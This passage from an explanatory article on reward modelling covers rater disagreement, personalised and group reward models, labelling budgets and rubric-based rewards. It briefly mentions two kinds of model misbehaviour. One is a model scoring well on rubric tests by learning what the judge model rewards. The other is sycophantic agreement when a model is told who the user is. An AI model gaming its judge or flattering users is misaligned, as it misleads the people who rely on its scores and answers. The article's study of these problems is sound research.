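| Average 0, spread 3 | 74% | 26% |

Raters agree about the first response, so it beats almost anything worse and loses to almost anything better. They disagree about the second, so some prefer it even to the strong opponent. In real data, most responses appear in only one or two comparisons, so the model has to learn these patterns from groups of similar responses.

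A second version of the method assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent a response that half the raters love and half hate, which a single bell curve can't do.

To describe a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average of s²)

An r² near 1 means that the text explains nearly all the variation in scores, and a lower value suggests more hidden context. This measure was tested on HH-RLHF, in which some workers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Combining the two sets without saying which was which deliberately creates hidden context.

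| Training data | r² with an average and a spread | r² with fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data under one version and unmixed data under the other, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same version.

The spread can also change what a model learns. The researchers collected pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model past its safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. The researchers then scored each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, which for a bell curve is μ - 2.33s. With the fixed-score version, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary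 helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. Harmful responses tended to have a wide spread because one group of workers had rewarded them and the other had penalised them.

This rule is better suited to judging safety than taste, because the same caution would count against a poem that some people love and others dislike. For example, a response with an average of 1 and a spread of 1 gets -1.33, and loses to one with an average of 0 and a spread of 0.3, which gets -0.70.

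A wide range also doesn't show whether raters had different values, followed different instructions or made mistakes. The formula treats the scores of the two responses as unrelated, which is seldom true of tastes. Still, Zhang and colleagues' models that predicted a spread recognised divided pairs better than single-score models did, which suggests the approach also works for disagreements that nobody created deliberately. The developer needs rater identifiers to find out who disagrees.

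### A score for each person or group

With rater identifiers, a reward model can predict what a particular rater would choose, but this is difficult because most people provide few choices. Suppose a developer wants to know whether someone prefers short answers. A person with no preference would pick the shorter response at least six times out of eight about 14% of the time, but at least 15 times out of 20 only 2% of the time. Twenty choices are therefore a reasonable minimum for detecting one strong preference, and everyone's taste depends on more than one feature.

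Peng, Bigham and Wu reduce the number by borrowing from earlier raters. Their method starts by giving equal weight to everyone in the existing dataset. It then shows the new user a pair of screens chosen so that the answer should best reveal whom she resembles, and updates the weights:

new weight of an earlier rater ∝ old weight × probability that this rater would have given the same answer

If one earlier rater had an 80% chance of giving the new rater's answer and another had a 40% chance, their weights change from equal to 67% and 33%. After three such answers, the weights are 89% and 11%. To predict her choice between two new screens, the method finds similar pairs in the dataset and combines the earlier raters' choices, giving the most weight to the raters she most resembles.

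Eight comparisons took two or three minutes and raised accuracy from 61.1% to 62.1%, so almost all of the accuracy came from what the earlier raters had in common rather than from knowing the individual. The strongest alternative method reached 59.8%. The researchers mention other studies that used 10 to 100 choices per person.

In a live test, 12 new users compared screens that a model had generated for the researchers' 20 new prompts. The personal method's picks won 60% of their comparisons. An AI judge that had read each user's description of their tastes chose from the same candidates, and its picks won 51%. Choices may reveal preferences that people don't think to write down. But the test did not include the same method without the eight personal choices, so the advantage could have come mostly from the earlier raters' shared taste.

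Group models use a separate score for each group, instead of one for everyone or one for each person. If the developer knows the groups in advance, such as doctors and patients, one choice per person is enough because each group's choices can be pooled. If the developer has to discover the groups, each person must make at least two choices. Suppose that 60% of choices favour accuracy and 40% favour friendliness. With one choice per person, nobody can tell whether there are two camps. With two choices per person, two camps would mean that 60% of people choose accuracy both times and 40% choose friendliness both times. If everyone instead chose at random with the same 60/40 odds, 48% would choose one of each.

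Known groups carry a different risk. A model that gives every older user what older raters preferred on average will misjudge many of them.

### How to spend 1,000 judgements

Extra questions and extra raters draw on the same budget. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 judgements, each a choice between a more accurate response and a friendlier one. The developer could have one rater judge each of 1,000 pairs, or four raters judge each of 250 pairs.

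In one possible population, 75% of raters would pick the accurate response in every pair. In another, all raters would pick it in 75% of pairs, perhaps those with factual questions, and none would pick it in the rest.

| Expected result | 75% of raters pick accuracy in every pair | Everyone picks accuracy in 75% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, one rater: wins for accuracy | 750 | 750 |
| 250 pairs, four raters: all four agree | 80 pairs | 250 pairs |
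| 250 pairs, four raters: three against one | 117 pairs | 0 |
| 250 pairs, four raters: two against two | 53 pairs | 0 |

The overall count from 1,000 single judgements is the same for both populations. The developer could find the split between factual and other questions by sorting the prompts, but only if she thought to look for it. Four raters per pair immediately distinguish the two populations. They do not reliably show whether people are divided on any one pair, because four raters will all agree 32% of the time even when a quarter of the population would disagree with them. They also do not show whether a split comes from taste or error.

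The wider design is better for learning what usually wins. Its estimate of the 75% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points in either population. The narrower design matches this in the first population, but in the second its four raters all give the same answer, so its standard error rises to 2.7 points. The wider design also provides four times as many prompts and responses for training the reward model.

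Research on labelling budgets is consistent with this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports that each further label on the same item helped less. In one dataset, the first extra label reduced the error in predicting people's labels by 0.58 on a logarithmic scale, and the second by 0.22. When the aim was broad coverage, spreading the budget across items did better in all 15 conditions tested.

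Other aims require more raters per item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best allocation depends on the objective. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the ideal number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

A compromise is to judge 800 pairs once and 50 pairs four times, which also takes 1,000 judgments. The 50 repeated pairs give a rough estimate of how common disagreement is. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to the items most likely to divide people. But in its results, predicted and actual disagreement were only moderately correlated, and the models often underestimated disagreement on items where people took opposite sides. It would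 therefore be safer to choose at least some of the 50 pairs at random.

### Training on rubrics

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used rubrics as the reward itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) replaces the single learned score with a checklist that a judge model applies to each response. The trained models outperformed strong baselines on both rubric-scored tests and multiple-choice questions with known answers. The multiple-choice result is more convincing, because a model could do well on the rubric-scored tests just by learning what the judge model scores highly.

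*Open Rubric System* (2026) adapts its criteria to each pair of responses, following written principles that people can inspect and edit. It averaged 89.4 on four tests of agreement with human preferences, compared with 84.3 for the best openly available reward model that gives a single score. Rubrics can therefore predict choices well, even though the rationales in *HelpSteer2-Preference* did not help. Rubrics also take more computation to apply, since a single-score model needs about as much as generating one token, whereas a judge that writes an explanation may generate hundreds.

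These results don't show that the rubrics contain people's reasons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when they predict the recorded winner. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers images as well as text, generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and keeps those that lead a judge to the recorded winner. If raters picked a response only because it was long, a rubric that rewards thoroughness would pass this check even though thoroughness wasn't their reason. A rubric inferred from choices puts a pattern in those choices into words, so it can't recover a reason that wasn't recorded with them.

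Rubrics that people write don't have this weakness, but they can leave out whatever nobody thought of. *C2* (2026) criticises current methods for assuming that rubrics are correct and overlooking the risks of incomplete or misleading ones. It also notes that relying on human authors limits how many rubrics a developer can produce.

A developer can reduce the risk that a rubric omits something by continuing to collect overall choices. If two responses satisfy the rubric equally well and 75% of raters still prefer one, the rubric is missing something, and those raters' rationales may show what.

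### Who sets the weights

Separate scores have to be combined into one before training can use them. Suppose response A gets 4 for accuracy and 2 for tone, and response B gets 3 and 4. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, A wins by 3.6 to 3.2. If the two count equally, B wins by 3.5 to 3.0. So raters who agree on every score can still disagree about which response should win, because they weight the scores differently.

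With a plain choice, each rater does this weighing herself, which is an advantage of the original task. When developers set the weights, they take over a decision that raters used to make. Developers can instead estimate the weights from raters' overall choices, but using one set of weights for everyone brings back the problems of pooling.

The reply is that anyone who reads a rubric that gives accuracy 80% can at least object to it, whereas the weights inside an ordinary reward model are hidden even from its designers. Whether the designers may set the weights depends on which of Coyne's three jobs the raters were hired to do. The designers may choose them if raters only extend the designers' judgement, but if raters have authority, they should decide the weights too.

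### When a personal score learns a bias

A personal model removes much of the need to weigh one person's tastes against another's, but it can preserve a person's mistakes. Someone who believes a medical myth will tend to choose answers that repeat it, and a model trained on her choices will learn to give more such answers. In a pooled dataset, other people's choices might have outweighed hers. The same could happen with prejudice or a taste for flattery. Some models already agree too readily when given a description of the user.

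One safeguard is to personalise only some criteria. A model could learn from each user how long, formal or technical its answers should be, while using the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone. This requires data that separate the criteria, because choices alone don't show whether a user liked an answer for being short or for repeating a myth.
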